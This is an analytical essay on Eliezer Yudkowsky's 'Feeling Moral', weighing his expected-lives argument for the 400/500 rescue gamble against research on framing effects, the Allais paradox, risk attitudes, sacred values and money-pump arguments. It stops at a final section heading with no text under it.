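# "Feeling Moral": Yudkowsky's Argument for Choosing by Expected Lives Saved

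## What the essay says and how it came to be written

*Feeling Moral* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, about how to choose between two ways of saving lives. Yudkowsky first published it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 January 2008, under the title "Circular Altruism", and later reworked it as a chapter of his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). Its slogan, "shut up and multiply", caught on among his readers as shorthand for trusting calculation over intuition.

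The essay opens with a dilemma, the 400/500 choice. A disease or a war is killing people, and there are only enough resources for one of two measures. The first saves 400 people for certain. The second has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Yudkowsky writes that most people choose the first, which he thinks is foolish.

His reason is a piece of arithmetic. The expected value of an option is each possible result multiplied by its probability, with the products then added up. Counted in lives:

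- sure rescue: 1 × 400 = 400
- gamble: (0.9 × 500) + (0.1 × 0) = 450

The gamble saves 50 more lives on average than the certain option. It would still save more on average at any chance of success above 80%, since 80% of 500 is 400.

The figure of 450 is an average, so a rescuer who faces the choice once and gambles will save either 500 people or none. Over a thousand such choices, gambling every time would save about 450,000 people, against 400,000 for always taking the sure option. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a smaller example in *On expected utility, part 2*: save one person for certain, or flip a coin and save five on heads and nobody on tails. The coin flip has an expected value of 2.5 lives, and Carlsmith prefers it. The expected value of his gamble is two and a half times that of the sure option, while Yudkowsky's is only an eighth higher, so a person could easily accept the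 first gamble and reject the second.

Expected utility is the same sum taken over how good each result is, which need not rise in proportion to the number of dollars or lives involved. For example, a first $10,000 can transform a poor person's life and a tenth $10,000 does less, so a poor person can sensibly turn down a gamble with the higher expected value in dollars. If lives worked like that, the sure rescue could have the higher expected utility, but the effect would have to be large. If the first 400 people each count as one, saving nobody counts as zero, and the last hundred each count as some fraction of one, the sure rescue has the higher expected utility only when that fraction is below about 0.44. Someone who defends saving the 400 on these grounds therefore has to hold that the last hundred people each matter less than half as much as each of the others.

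Yudkowsky uses "expected value" for the sum at the start of the essay and switches to "expected utility" a few paragraphs later without comment. He can use the terms interchangeably because he assumes that every life adds the same amount of utility.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Each life saved counts the same, however many other people the rescuer saves.
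2. A chance of saving lives is worth that chance multiplied by the number of lives.
3. What draws people to the sure rescue is a feeling of comfort with certainty.
4. That feeling weighs almost nothing against a human life.
5. So the rescuer should take the 90% chance of saving 500.

Anyone who accepts the first two premises is risk-neutral about lives, meaning that they rank options only by the expected number of lives saved. The conclusion follows from those two premises alone. Premises 3 and 4 are for readers who have seen the calculation and still prefer to save 400 lives for certain.

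Yudkowsky supports the four unevenly. He defends the first only in a parenthesis, "Lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility", where marginal utility is the extra good that one more unit brings. The essay doesn't defend the second, although the two preceding chapters of the book, which are about consistency in choices between gambles, partly defend it. For the third he gives evidence that people's answers change when the wording changes. For the fourth he compares decades of a person's joys and pains with a moment's unease about a plan, and says that the unease "isn't even a feather in the scales".

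Put that way, the fourth premise is hard to dispute. The third seems easier to challenge. Someone might prefer the sure rescue because they think saving a hundred more people does not justify a one-in-ten risk of losing everyone. That may be a mistake, but it is a judgement about outcomes, and pointing out how little a feeling matters does not answer it.

### The rest of the essay

Yudkowsky supports the third premise by describing the dilemma a second way. In this version, either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that no one dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He writes that a majority now takes the gamble, "even though it's the same gamble", but he cites no experiment for either majority. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. The two descriptions match if exactly 500 people are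 in danger, which the first description doesn't state. Expected deaths are then 100 for the sure option and 50 for the gamble, the same gap of 50 as before.

Yudkowsky then makes up a speech for each side. The defender of the sure rescue asks how anyone can gamble with human lives. The defender of the gamble asks how anyone can condemn 100 people to certain death, and adds that even a 75% chance of saving everyone would be worth taking. He doesn't point it out, but this second speaker is wrong by Yudkowsky's own arithmetic, because 75% of 500 is 375, less than 400. Gambling at 75% because sharing the risk feels noble is the same kind of error as playing safe at 90%, so Yudkowsky is not recommending boldness.

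Yudkowsky then asks whether it would be better to spare a googolplex of people one hiccup each or to spare one person from being torn apart by sharks. A googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeroes, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeroes. He claims that if a hiccup is bad at all, some number of hiccups must be worse than the shark attack.

He then returns to ordinary life and to people who refuse to make such comparisons. Most of them treat human life as a sacred value that they will not trade against an ordinary value such as money, and they get angry at anyone who proposes the trade. He illustrates this with an anecdote about a team of researchers who worked out what a project would cost per life saved, found it good value, and recommended it to the government. The agency in charge rejected the report, saying that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then decided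 not to carry out the project.

This story neatly illustrates the harm of refusing to count. The agency's officials would not put a price on a life, and their scruple did not help the people the project would have saved. But Yudkowsky doesn't name the agency, the project or the researchers. In the 2008 post he apologised for this, explaining that his books were packed, and a reader asked for a citation under the post. The 2015 version omits the apology and still has no citation. Without a source, the anecdote works as a parable but can't show how often officials behave this way.

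The essay ends on motives. Yudkowsky writes that altruism is about getting help to other people, not about the warm feeling of being altruistic, and that someone who helps others for the sake of that feeling is being selfish. He grants that there is something fierce about maximising in this way and describes "a small cold flame" at the centre of it. He also promises that people who give themselves over to it, without wishing they could be less rational, will get something back.

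### A transplant or mosquito nets

Yudkowsky describes two choices that a reader might really face, placing them between the passages on sharks and sacred values. One is whether to spend $50 on a console game or give it to charity. The other is whether to raise $700,000 for a single bone marrow transplant or spend the same money on mosquito nets "and prevent the malaria deaths of some 200 children".

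Dividing $700,000 by 200 gives $3,500 per death averted, which was a fair figure when the book came out. In the 2015 post *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimated that nets cost $3,340 per life saved and warned readers to use the number with caution. Its page *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to nets in 2022–2024, with each net costing about $6. At $5,500 per life, the $700,000 would save about 127 children.

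A newer figure is lower. In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant to date, $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expects the grant to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death. The full cost per death is higher because other funders are paying for much of the distribution.

These numbers are themselves expected values, and nobody will ever have a list of the 127 children. GiveWell's staff combine estimates of how many children malaria kills, how well nets protect them, and how long a net lasts. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that nets lower a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56% for each year of effective protection, depending on the place, and describes the available data on malaria deaths as imprecise.

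The uncertainty does little to strengthen the case for the transplant. Even if the operation were certain to save its patient, the nets would save more lives unless they were more than a hundred times less effective than GiveWell estimates. But the size of that margin also limits how much the example supports Yudkowsky's argument. In the 400/500 choice, the option with modestly more expected lives carries a real danger of saving nobody. The nets have an enormous advantage in expected lives, and because the money buys over 100,000 of them, they are very unlikely to save nobody. Someone who insisted on the sure 400 could therefore consistently choose the nets. The example counts against people who refuse to compare numbers of lives at all, but it has little bearing on the second premise, which is about how to weigh chances.

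The console game is a better test of that premise. Fifty dollars buys eight nets and, at $5,500 per life saved, gives roughly a 1 in 110 chance of saving someone. The donation will most likely save nobody. Anyone who thinks the donor should give anyway is already letting a small chance of a large good outweigh a certain pleasure, which is the kind of multiplication Yudkowsky wants.

### From blog post to book chapter

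The 2008 post, "Circular Altruism," doesn't include the comparison with the nets. It opens with the same dilemma in nearly the same words, but then uses dust specks and torture instead of hiccups and sharks. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be better for a googolplex of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye or for one person to be tortured for 50 years. He had earlier asked his readers a version of this question with an even larger number of people, and most had chosen the specks, many of them with some pride.

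The post includes an argument against preferring dust specks to torture that the book leaves out. Yudkowsky begins by comparing one person tortured for 50 years with a googol of people each tortured for one second less. Nearly everyone would rather it were the one person. He then repeats the step, each time making the harm very slightly milder and multiplying the number of victims by a googol. A googolplex is large enough to allow 10^98 such multiplications, which is enough to get from torture to a dust speck in tiny steps. Someone who prefers the smaller group at every step, but also prefers the specks to the torture, has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, which may be fun but doesn't get the driver anywhere.

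That circle gave the post its title, and it seems to be what readers took away. Members of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, later reread his old posts together. The short summary in the entry for this one, *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, leaves out the example of saving 400 or 500 people and gives the principle that if policy A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on, then A should be better than Z.

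Removing the chain makes the book version easier to read and less grim, but it also removes part of the argument. The claim that enough hiccups would outweigh a shark attack now rests on the phrase "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence", and a reader who wants to know where the incoherence lies has to look up the steps in the 2008 version.

The post also contained an error that matters to the argument. Judging by the early replies, Yudkowsky first gave the sure option in the second description as 400 deaths. An anonymous commenter pointed out that he must mean 100, and he corrected the text. With 400 deaths, the two descriptions don't present the same choice. One reader calculated from the uncorrected figures that the sure option meant 400 expected deaths and the gamble 50, a difference large enough to explain choosing the gamble without any appeal to psychology.

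In the book, the essay belongs to a sequence called "Quantified Humanism", where it follows two chapters on the Allais paradox. In this paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais, people choose a certain prize over a slightly riskier and larger one, then reverse their choice when both prizes become unlikely. Yudkowsky mostly discusses it in dollars, but in the second chapter, *Zut Allais!* (2008), he replaces $24,000 with 24,000 lives, which brings the example close to the opening of "Feeling Moral". On the blog, two more essays, "Allais Malaise" and "Against Discount Rates", came between *Zut Allais!* and "Feeling Moral", as the wiki page *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* records.

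Two days before Yudkowsky posted "Circular Altruism", a reader asked him in the comments on "Zut Allais!" when he would condense his posts into a reasonably compact bestseller. He replied that he would not do so yet, because he had to write the extra details on the blog "before I can leave them out of the book".

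## Why a sure rescue feels right, and what that feeling shows

Yudkowsky attributes the appeal of the sure rescue to comfort with certainty. The psychology behind that idea includes risk aversion, the certainty effect and the framing effect, and the essay does not distinguish between them. Each requires different evidence, and only some of that evidence counts against a person who saves the 400.

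A single choice can show risk aversion, if someone takes the safer option even though the gamble has an equal or higher expected value. The certainty effect is the tendency to give a drop from certain to probable more weight than an equal proportional drop between two uncertain chances, and detecting it requires a pair of choices. Detecting a framing effect requires two descriptions of the same choice. The 400/500 choice on its own can therefore show only risk aversion.

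### The certainty effect, in dollars and in lives

In his chapter introducing the Allais paradox, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky poses two choices. The first is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. He writes that most people prefer the certain money in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

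The second pair offers the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning cut to 34% of its former size (34% of 33/34 is 33%). Under the independence axiom, if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, whatever happens otherwise. Cutting both chances in the same proportion should therefore not change which option people prefer, but for most people it apparently does.

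The 400/500 choice converts easily into the same kind of test:

- 400 lives for certain, or a 90% chance of saving 500
- a 10% chance of saving 400, or a 9% chance of saving 500

Let u(400) and u(500) stand for how good it is to save that many people, with saving nobody counted as zero. Someone who takes the sure rescue must hold that u(400) is more than 0.9 × u(500). Someone who prefers the 9% chance of saving 500 must hold that 0.09 × u(500) is more than 0.1 × u(400), which means u(400) is less than 0.9 × u(500). No pair of values satisfies both conditions, so a person who makes both choices is not maximising expected utility.

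Someone who chooses the 400 both times is consistent with expected utility. They value saving 400 people at more than nine-tenths of saving 500, which is unusual. Choosing the 500 both times is consistent too. Choosing the 90% gamble and then the 10% chance of 400 also violates expected utility. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* notes that this reverse pattern is less well known but common in some sets of problems.

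Yudkowsky accepts the point about money. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Allais Malaise*, he says that someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation, and has little use for another $3,000, should choose the $24,000 in both cases. He doesn't accept it about lives, because he thinks the last hundred people count as much as the first. But that is a claim about value, and people's preference for surely saving 400 can't show that it's right. If most people do choose the sure rescue, they are risk-averse about lives, but calling them inconsistent would require also asking them to choose between the 10% and 9% chances.

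Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* tried to defend the common pattern of choices by giving certainty a utility of its own. As a defence of the sure rescue, this fails for the reason the essay gives. The comfort of certainty would have to be worth more than 50 lives to make the sure rescue better than the gamble. If all the numbers of lives were ten times larger, it would have to be worth more than 500. One reader saw that the value would have to grow without limit, and asked whether anyone would give their life to become certain of the outcome of a coin flip.

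### The disease problem

Yudkowsky's claim that a majority switches when the options mention deaths looks like a version of a finding that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In their experiment, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The same programs are also described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die under the first, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) report in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* that 72% of the original participants chose the sure program when the wording was about lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when it was about deaths.

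One-third of 600 is 200, so the two programs save the same number of lives on average. In the 400/500 choice, the sure option saves 50 fewer lives on average than the gamble. The 72% result therefore doesn't establish the essay's claim that "Most people choose option 1".

*Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, by the philosopher Yeo, is a closer match, though still not a direct test. Some participants imagined a ship's captain who finds 50 people on an island in a storm and can either save exactly 45 or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Other participants saw a version in which the captain can either save exactly five or take a 10% chance of saving all 50. Both groups could answer that morality requires the sure rescue, requires the gamble, or permits either. The least popular answer was that morality requires the sure rescue.

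The sample was small, with 98 usable responses after about half the participants failed an attention check, and the differences between the three answers could be chance. The expected values are equal here too. Still, if few people insist on the sure rescue when it saves as many lives on average as the gamble, it would be a little surprising if a large majority insisted on it when it saves 50 fewer. A majority might choose it anyway, because Yeo asked what the captain must do, and someone who answers "either" may well choose to save the 45.

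The framing effect has held up. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) estimates the difference between groups at about 0.60 standard deviations, which is like raising a success rate from 36% to 64%. In a meta-analysis he cites of more than 40 studies, 63% chose the sure option when the outcomes were worded as gains and 41% when they were worded as losses. Those majorities are smaller than the famous ones. Rachev and colleagues gave the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020 and found a larger effect than researchers had measured before the pandemic.

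The strength of the effect in Yudkowsky's dilemma is less clear. Kühberger describes a 2022 study that varied the probabilities, the number of lives and whether the expected values were equal, and in which the effect averaged about 26 percentage points. But DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, report evidence that the effect rises and then falls as the probability increases. A 90% chance is near the top of the scale, so the effect may be weaker there than at one-third.

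A difference between groups is also weak evidence of how many individuals switch. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) gave the same people both wordings of a slightly changed disease problem. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 71% took the sure option when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. Only about a fifth of this group changed their answer.

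### What "400 saved" leaves out

An old objection to the experiment is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both success and failure. When Kühberger changed the description in the 1990s to say that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people interpret "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved". In his experiments, the effect also disappeared when the wording accounted for everyone or said "exactly".

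The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's dilemma, which doesn't say how many people are in danger. If "save 400 lives" means at least 400, the sure rescue might save 460, which would beat the gamble by the essay's own measure, expected lives saved. A reader who chose the sure rescue on that reading would not have made an arithmetic mistake.

Later work supports part of this objection. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) wrote nine descriptions of the options in terms of gains and nine in terms of losses, and compared all 81 pairings in samples of 906 and 521 people. People's choices depended substantially on whether a description mentioned good outcomes, bad outcomes or both, but a considerable framing effect remained.

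Only 97 of those participants had chosen between fully described options, so *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* tested that case again, using a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched the US population. The effect persisted among the 477 who saw complete descriptions. Incomplete wording therefore explains some of the switch, and probably a good deal of it in Yudkowsky's version, but some people respond to the wording even when they have all the facts.

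### Love of certainty or dread of zero

Yudkowsky assumes that people choose the sure option because it is certain. But in the standard Allais choices, the certain option is also the only one that rules out getting nothing, so the usual answers could come from wanting certainty or from wanting to avoid getting nothing. In *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) designed an experiment to separate the two motives.

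Each of the 96 participants chose six times between a safer and a riskier lottery. In every pair, both lotteries had an 89% chance of paying a shared amount. The remaining 11% paid $8 in the safer lottery, but in the riskier one it was split into a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. The shared amount was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20, depending on the pair. The safer lottery was certain only when the shared amount was $8, so someone who loves certainty would choose it only in that pair. It ruled out getting nothing in every pair except the $0 one, so someone who dreads getting nothing would choose it in the other five.

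Thirteen people followed the pattern for dread of zero, and nobody followed the pattern for love of certainty. Half the group, 50 people, answered as expected utility predicts. In a version with imaginary prizes in the millions, 30 of 153 people followed the pattern for dread of zero and 10 followed the pattern for love of certainty.

Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues also ran a test built like the pair of rescues above, comparing $30 for certain with an 80% chance of $40, and then dividing both chances by four. Of 198 people, 13% took the sure $30 and then switched to the $40, while 7% switched the other way. When losing paid $1 instead of nothing, both figures were 11%. Results from another task with the same people were mixed, so dread of zero probably isn't the full explanation.

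If the same holds for lives, the third premise of Yudkowsky's argument is wrong about the people it describes, because they would be trying to avoid the outcome in which everyone dies. But dread of that outcome doesn't justify the inconsistent pair of answers. In the second choice, trying to save 500 lives instead of 400 raises the chance of saving nobody by one percentage point instead of ten, and it shrinks the possible gain in the same proportion. However terrible it is to save nobody, a person who avoids the risk in the first choice has the same reason to avoid it in the second.

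*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence about choices involving lives. Participants judged whether someone should kill one bystander to lower the risk of death for a group of eight by 25 percentage points. On a scale from −5 to 5, support averaged 0.35 when this took the risk from 25% to zero and 0.81 when it took it from 100% to 75%, so making the group completely safe did not increase support. Certainty of harm did seem to matter. People mildly supported saving two people by raising the risk to four bystanders from 0% to 25%, but opposed it when the risk rose from 75% to 100%. That fits the defender of the gamble in Yudkowsky's essay, who is horrified at condemning 100 people to certain death. Neither result supports the idea that people place extra value on a rescue because it is certain.

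The Allais pattern in money is real but depends on the probabilities and prizes. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the switch more likely when the second pair cuts the chances drastically and when the smaller prize is close to the larger one. The rescue choices meet both conditions, since the second pair cuts the chances to a tenth and 400 is close to 500. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, conclude that random error cannot explain the pattern.

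Whether the switch is a mistake is harder to settle. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared ways of testing this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Misunderstanding the options did not explain the switch. Results from similar tasks without risk, where an answer could be objectively wrong, at first suggested that the switch was an error. But much of the resemblance between people's answers in the two kinds of task came from people who thought the riskless tasks were risky, and it shrank sharply once the researchers allowed for this. Judged by people's confidence in their answers, the choices without the switch were the more doubtful ones. The psychological evidence alone therefore doesn't show that the switch is irrational, and the case that it is has to rest on the independence axiom.

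### An unreliable feeling and a trusted sum

The framing evidence shows that feelings about a rescue can change when the rescue itself has not. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that favours saving the sure 400, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the feeling that favours the gamble. That second feeling leads the speaker in the essay's mock speech to accept even a 75% chance. If feelings mislead in both directions, the case for the gamble depends on multiplying lives by probability, and that method needs its own justification.

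Paul Gowder, one of Yudkowsky's critics, made roughly this objection: utilitarianism depends on intuitions too, and Yudkowsky had not argued for the ones he was using. Yudkowsky replied in the next chapter of the book, *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. He agrees that arguments have to start from intuitions, and says that a mind without them would be no better than a rock. But he separates intuitions about which goals to pursue from intuitions about how to reach them, and thinks the second kind are very unreliable. One of his examples is an Israeli study in which people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. Nobody concludes from this that saving eight children is less valuable than saving one.

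Yudkowsky also argues that the choice to save one life shouldn't depend on how many people are alive elsewhere, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. He adds that spending $100 on one effort that saves 50,000 people does more good than spending $20 apiece on five efforts that save 5,000 people each.

This answer gives good support to the premise that each life counts the same, and the study of the eight children shows how badly people judge quantities by feeling alone. The answer gives much less support to the premise about chances. In the $100 example every outcome is certain, so wanting to save as many people as possible is enough to decide. That isn't enough in the 400/500 choice, because the gamble saves more people if it succeeds and fewer if it fails. For the premise about chances, Yudkowsky points to the proofs and the money pump, but a critic can question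 the proofs' axioms.

McKenzie and colleagues question a different assumption, that a rational person must always have a definite preference. Suppose someone cares about both saving the extra hundred people and avoiding a disaster, but has never decided how much each matters relative to the other. Their values then don't determine an answer, so if they choose differently when the wording changes, neither choice goes against anything they value. Many people seem comfortable changing their answer in this way. Those who did so in the disease problem rated it as somewhat reasonable, and reading arguments for and against consistency had little effect on them.

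The defence is easier to accept for the disease problem than for the 400/500 choice. McKenzie and colleagues point out that when expected values are equal, even a risk-neutral person can choose either option without error. In the 400/500 choice, the expected values are 450 and 400 lives, so the defence works only for people whose values are too vague for a difference of 50 lives to settle the choice. Some people's values may be that vague, but it would still be troubling if an official's decision about who lives depended on how a memo was worded.

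### Sacred values and the charge of selfishness

The essay also blames sacred values for the refusal to calculate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, people thought worse of a hospital administrator who deliberated for a long time over a taboo trade-off, even if the administrator then saved the child.

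This explains the anger in Yudkowsky's anecdote about the agency that would not put a price on a life. It doesn't explain a preference for saving 400 people for certain, because that choice compares lives with lives and doesn't involve money. Someone willing to put a price on a life could still refuse the gamble.

Yudkowsky is more patient with the refusal in his reply to Gowder than in the essay. He suggests that talk of sacredness signals a commitment without loopholes, and that a rule with exceptions sounds like one that somebody plans to abuse. One commenter went further and argued that a flat ban on trading other people's lives for money could have the best expected consequences, if allowing such trades would lead to enough abuse. The commenter didn't believe this, but a person could make the argument without being squeamish about numbers.

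Yudkowsky also accuses people of selfishness if they act for the "warm fuzzy feeling" of altruism. When that is their motive, he has a point. A rescuer who accepts that the gamble is better for the victims, but rejects it because they couldn't bear to live with failure, has put their own peace of mind first.

But Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people choose the sure rescue because they want to feel virtuous. People also show the Allais pattern when they are playing for their own money, where altruism isn't involved. Kühberger reports a framing effect in starlings, which respond differently to the same food rewards depending on whether they have been trained to expect one pellet or seven. A wish to feel virtuous is a poor explanation of a bias in rescuers if the bias also appears in gamblers and birds.

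People can also have unselfish reasons for choosing the sure rescue. Yeo lists two from the philosophical literature: a rescuer who doesn't know how much risk the victims would accept should err on the side of caution, and there may be a duty to guard against the worst outcome. Solidarity, the idea that everyone should share the same chance, is an equally unselfish reason for choosing the gamble. Someone moved by any of these reasons may be weighing the risk badly, but they are thinking about the people in danger.

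## Whether the larger expected number should decide

The case for the gamble depends on Yudkowsky's premises about the equal value of lives and how much weight to give probabilities. The first premise doesn't follow from expected utility theory, which leaves open how utility rises with the number of people saved.

Suppose the utility of a rescue is the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 400 people for certain scores 20, and a 90% chance of saving 500 scores 0.9 × 22.36, or about 20.1. The gamble still wins narrowly, even though the last hundred people add less than a quarter as much utility as the first hundred. The sure rescue wins only if the value of additional lives falls off faster, as with the cube root, which gives it 7.37 against 7.14 for the gamble.

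A rescuer who uses the cube root also has to say where the count starts. If someone else has already saved 10,000 people that day and they count toward the total, the sure rescue raises the total to 10,400, and the gamble has a 90% chance of raising it to 10,500. The gamble is now better, because it adds 0.32 to the cube root on average, while the sure rescue adds 0.28. The right choice would then depend on how many people others had saved elsewhere, which is a good reason to side with Yudkowsky about the value of each life.

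But valuing every life equally doesn't settle whether to maximize the expected number saved. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble's expected loss is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would take it. Intuitively, either choice seems rational, even if the patient values every remaining year equally. Expected utility theory can allow for this if the utility curve reflects the patient's attitude to risk as well as the value of the years. A rescuer could likewise agree that the 500th life matters as much as the first and still have a curved utility function. In his parenthesis about marginal utility, Yudkowsky treats equal value and risk-neutrality as the same thing.

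Some decision theorists think ethics should settle how much risk to take with lives. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney objects that this leaves decision theory incomplete, because it seems clear that people should maximise the expected good in ordinary cases. He looks for a better justification in stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Considering only the lives at stake in the rescue, the gamble doesn't dominate, because it is less likely to save at least 400 people. But the rescuer is also unsure how much good and bad the rest of the world contains. If that uncertainty is wide enough, the gamble can dominate when the value of the rest of the world is included. Even a cautious person then has a reason to gamble, provided they care about how well the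 whole world goes and not only about their own rescue.

### A daughter in the crowd

Yudkowsky's best argument for the gamble comes in a later post, *Something to Protect*. He asks the reader to imagine that their daughter is one of the 500, without knowing which one. Her chance of surviving is 80% under the sure rescue, since 400 of the 500 live, and 90% under the gamble. He concludes that altruists should choose the gamble, as her parent would, because everyone in the crowd is somebody's son or daughter.

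This argument does not depend on the dispute about curves. One person either lives or dies, so there is no total to count, and a 90% chance of living is better than an 80% chance however cautious the parent is. The same is true for each of the 500, so if they care only about their own survival, they would all reject the certain option that a cautious rescuer would choose for them.

With two daughters in the crowd, the answer is less clear. If the rescuers pick the 400 at random, the sure rescue gives a 64% chance that both girls live and a 4% chance that both die. The gamble gives a 90% chance that both live and a 10% chance that both die. The gamble still saves more daughters on average, 1.8 against 1.6, but a parent whose greatest fear is losing both could reasonably choose the sure rescue. Risk aversion matters again for anyone who cares about more than one of the people in danger, including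 villagers who want their village to survive.

### When the 400 have names

Now suppose everyone knows who the 400 are, perhaps because they live on the near bank of a flooded river. The gamble lowers their chance of survival from 100% to 90% and raises the other hundred's from zero to 90%. The expected numbers haven't changed, since on average 40 of the 400 would die and 90 of the other hundred would be saved. If people voted purely for their own survival, all 500 would have chosen the gamble when nobody knew who the 400 were, but now it would lose by 400 votes to 100.

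Contractualists hold that the rules people live by must be justifiable to each person, but they disagree about how to treat risk. As Thoma explains, some ask whether the risk was justifiable to each person beforehand, while others ask whether the eventual outcome is. On the first view, each of the 400 can complain that the gamble lowers their chance of survival by ten percentage points, and each of the other hundred can complain that the certain rescue lowers theirs by 90. The larger complaint favours the gamble, and so does the idea that fairness means giving everyone the same chance. The comparison is harder on the second view, because if the gamble fails, 400 people die whom the rescuer could have saved for certain, and each of them has as strong a complaint as anyone could have.

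Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. The economist John Harsanyi had them assume an equal chance of being anyone in society. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak adopts this assumption to represent the idea of treating everyone equally. If the 500 reason in this way, their names stop mattering, and everyone again compares an 80% chance of being saved with a 90% chance.

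The 400 can answer that they do know who they are. Buchak says that her view escapes John Rawls's charge that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons, but Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her defence of it depends on a version of the equal-chance assumption. The gamble is still defensible when the 400 are known individuals, but unlike in the essay's version, it then puts particular people at risk for the sake of others.

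### The money pump

Yudkowsky defends the premise about chances mainly with the money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves them worse off for certain. His version uses the Allais prizes, but it works with lives too. Suppose a rescuer prefers saving 400 people for certain to a 90% chance of saving 500, but prefers a 9% chance of saving 500 to a 10% chance of saving 400. There is a 10% chance of an emergency tomorrow, and a switch sets which plan the rescue service will follow.

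There is a 10% chance of an emergency tonight, and the switch is set to the sure rescue, so this setting gives a 10% chance of saving 400 people. The rescuer prefers the other setting, which gives a 9% chance of saving 500, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the emergency then happens, the rescuer prefers the sure 400 and pays another penny to move the switch back. The rescuer has spent two pennies to return to the original setting. If there is no emergency, the rescuer has still lost the first penny.

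Several of Yudkowsky's readers replied that they would face such a choice only once. Under *Allais Malaise*, a commenter called Lee compared the pump to the question "But what if everyone did X?" and said he didn't have the preference when dealings were repeated. That reply fails against the pump, which needs only one emergency and two trades, but it is a fair answer to arguments from the long run. Over a hundred independent rescues, someone who always gambles has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving fewer people than someone who always plays safe, compared with one in ten in a single rescue. A person can therefore gamble throughout a series of rescues and refuse to gamble in a single one without contradiction.

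Yudkowsky answers in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* that the best choice in the long run is never different from the best choice in the short run. That is true for someone who is risk-neutral about lives, but whether to be risk-neutral is the point in dispute. His stronger point is that ten choices by one person have the same effect as one choice each by ten people. An official may face only one such rescue, but a government that lets all its officials choose the safer option will probably save fewer people overall.

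Foresight is a stronger defence, because a rescuer who sees the second trade coming can decline the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump, but builds others that work even against people who have it. In one that closely fits the rescue case, the switch starts at the gamble, and the rescuer knows that if the emergency happens, they will be free to move it to the sure rescue and will do so. Leaving the switch unlocked tonight therefore gives them a 10% chance of saving 400 people, when they prefer a 9% chance of saving 500. So they pay to lock it at the gamble, although they could have had the same plan for nothing by leaving the switch where it was.

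They might reply that they will make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this reply. In his money pump, he assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open, and someone who thinks earlier plans also matter will not accept that.

Even if the money pump works, it can exploit only people who hold both preferences, not someone who chooses to save the 400 both times. It is an argument for having some consistent utility function, but it can't show that utility must rise in proportion to the number of lives saved.

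### Giving the chances different weights

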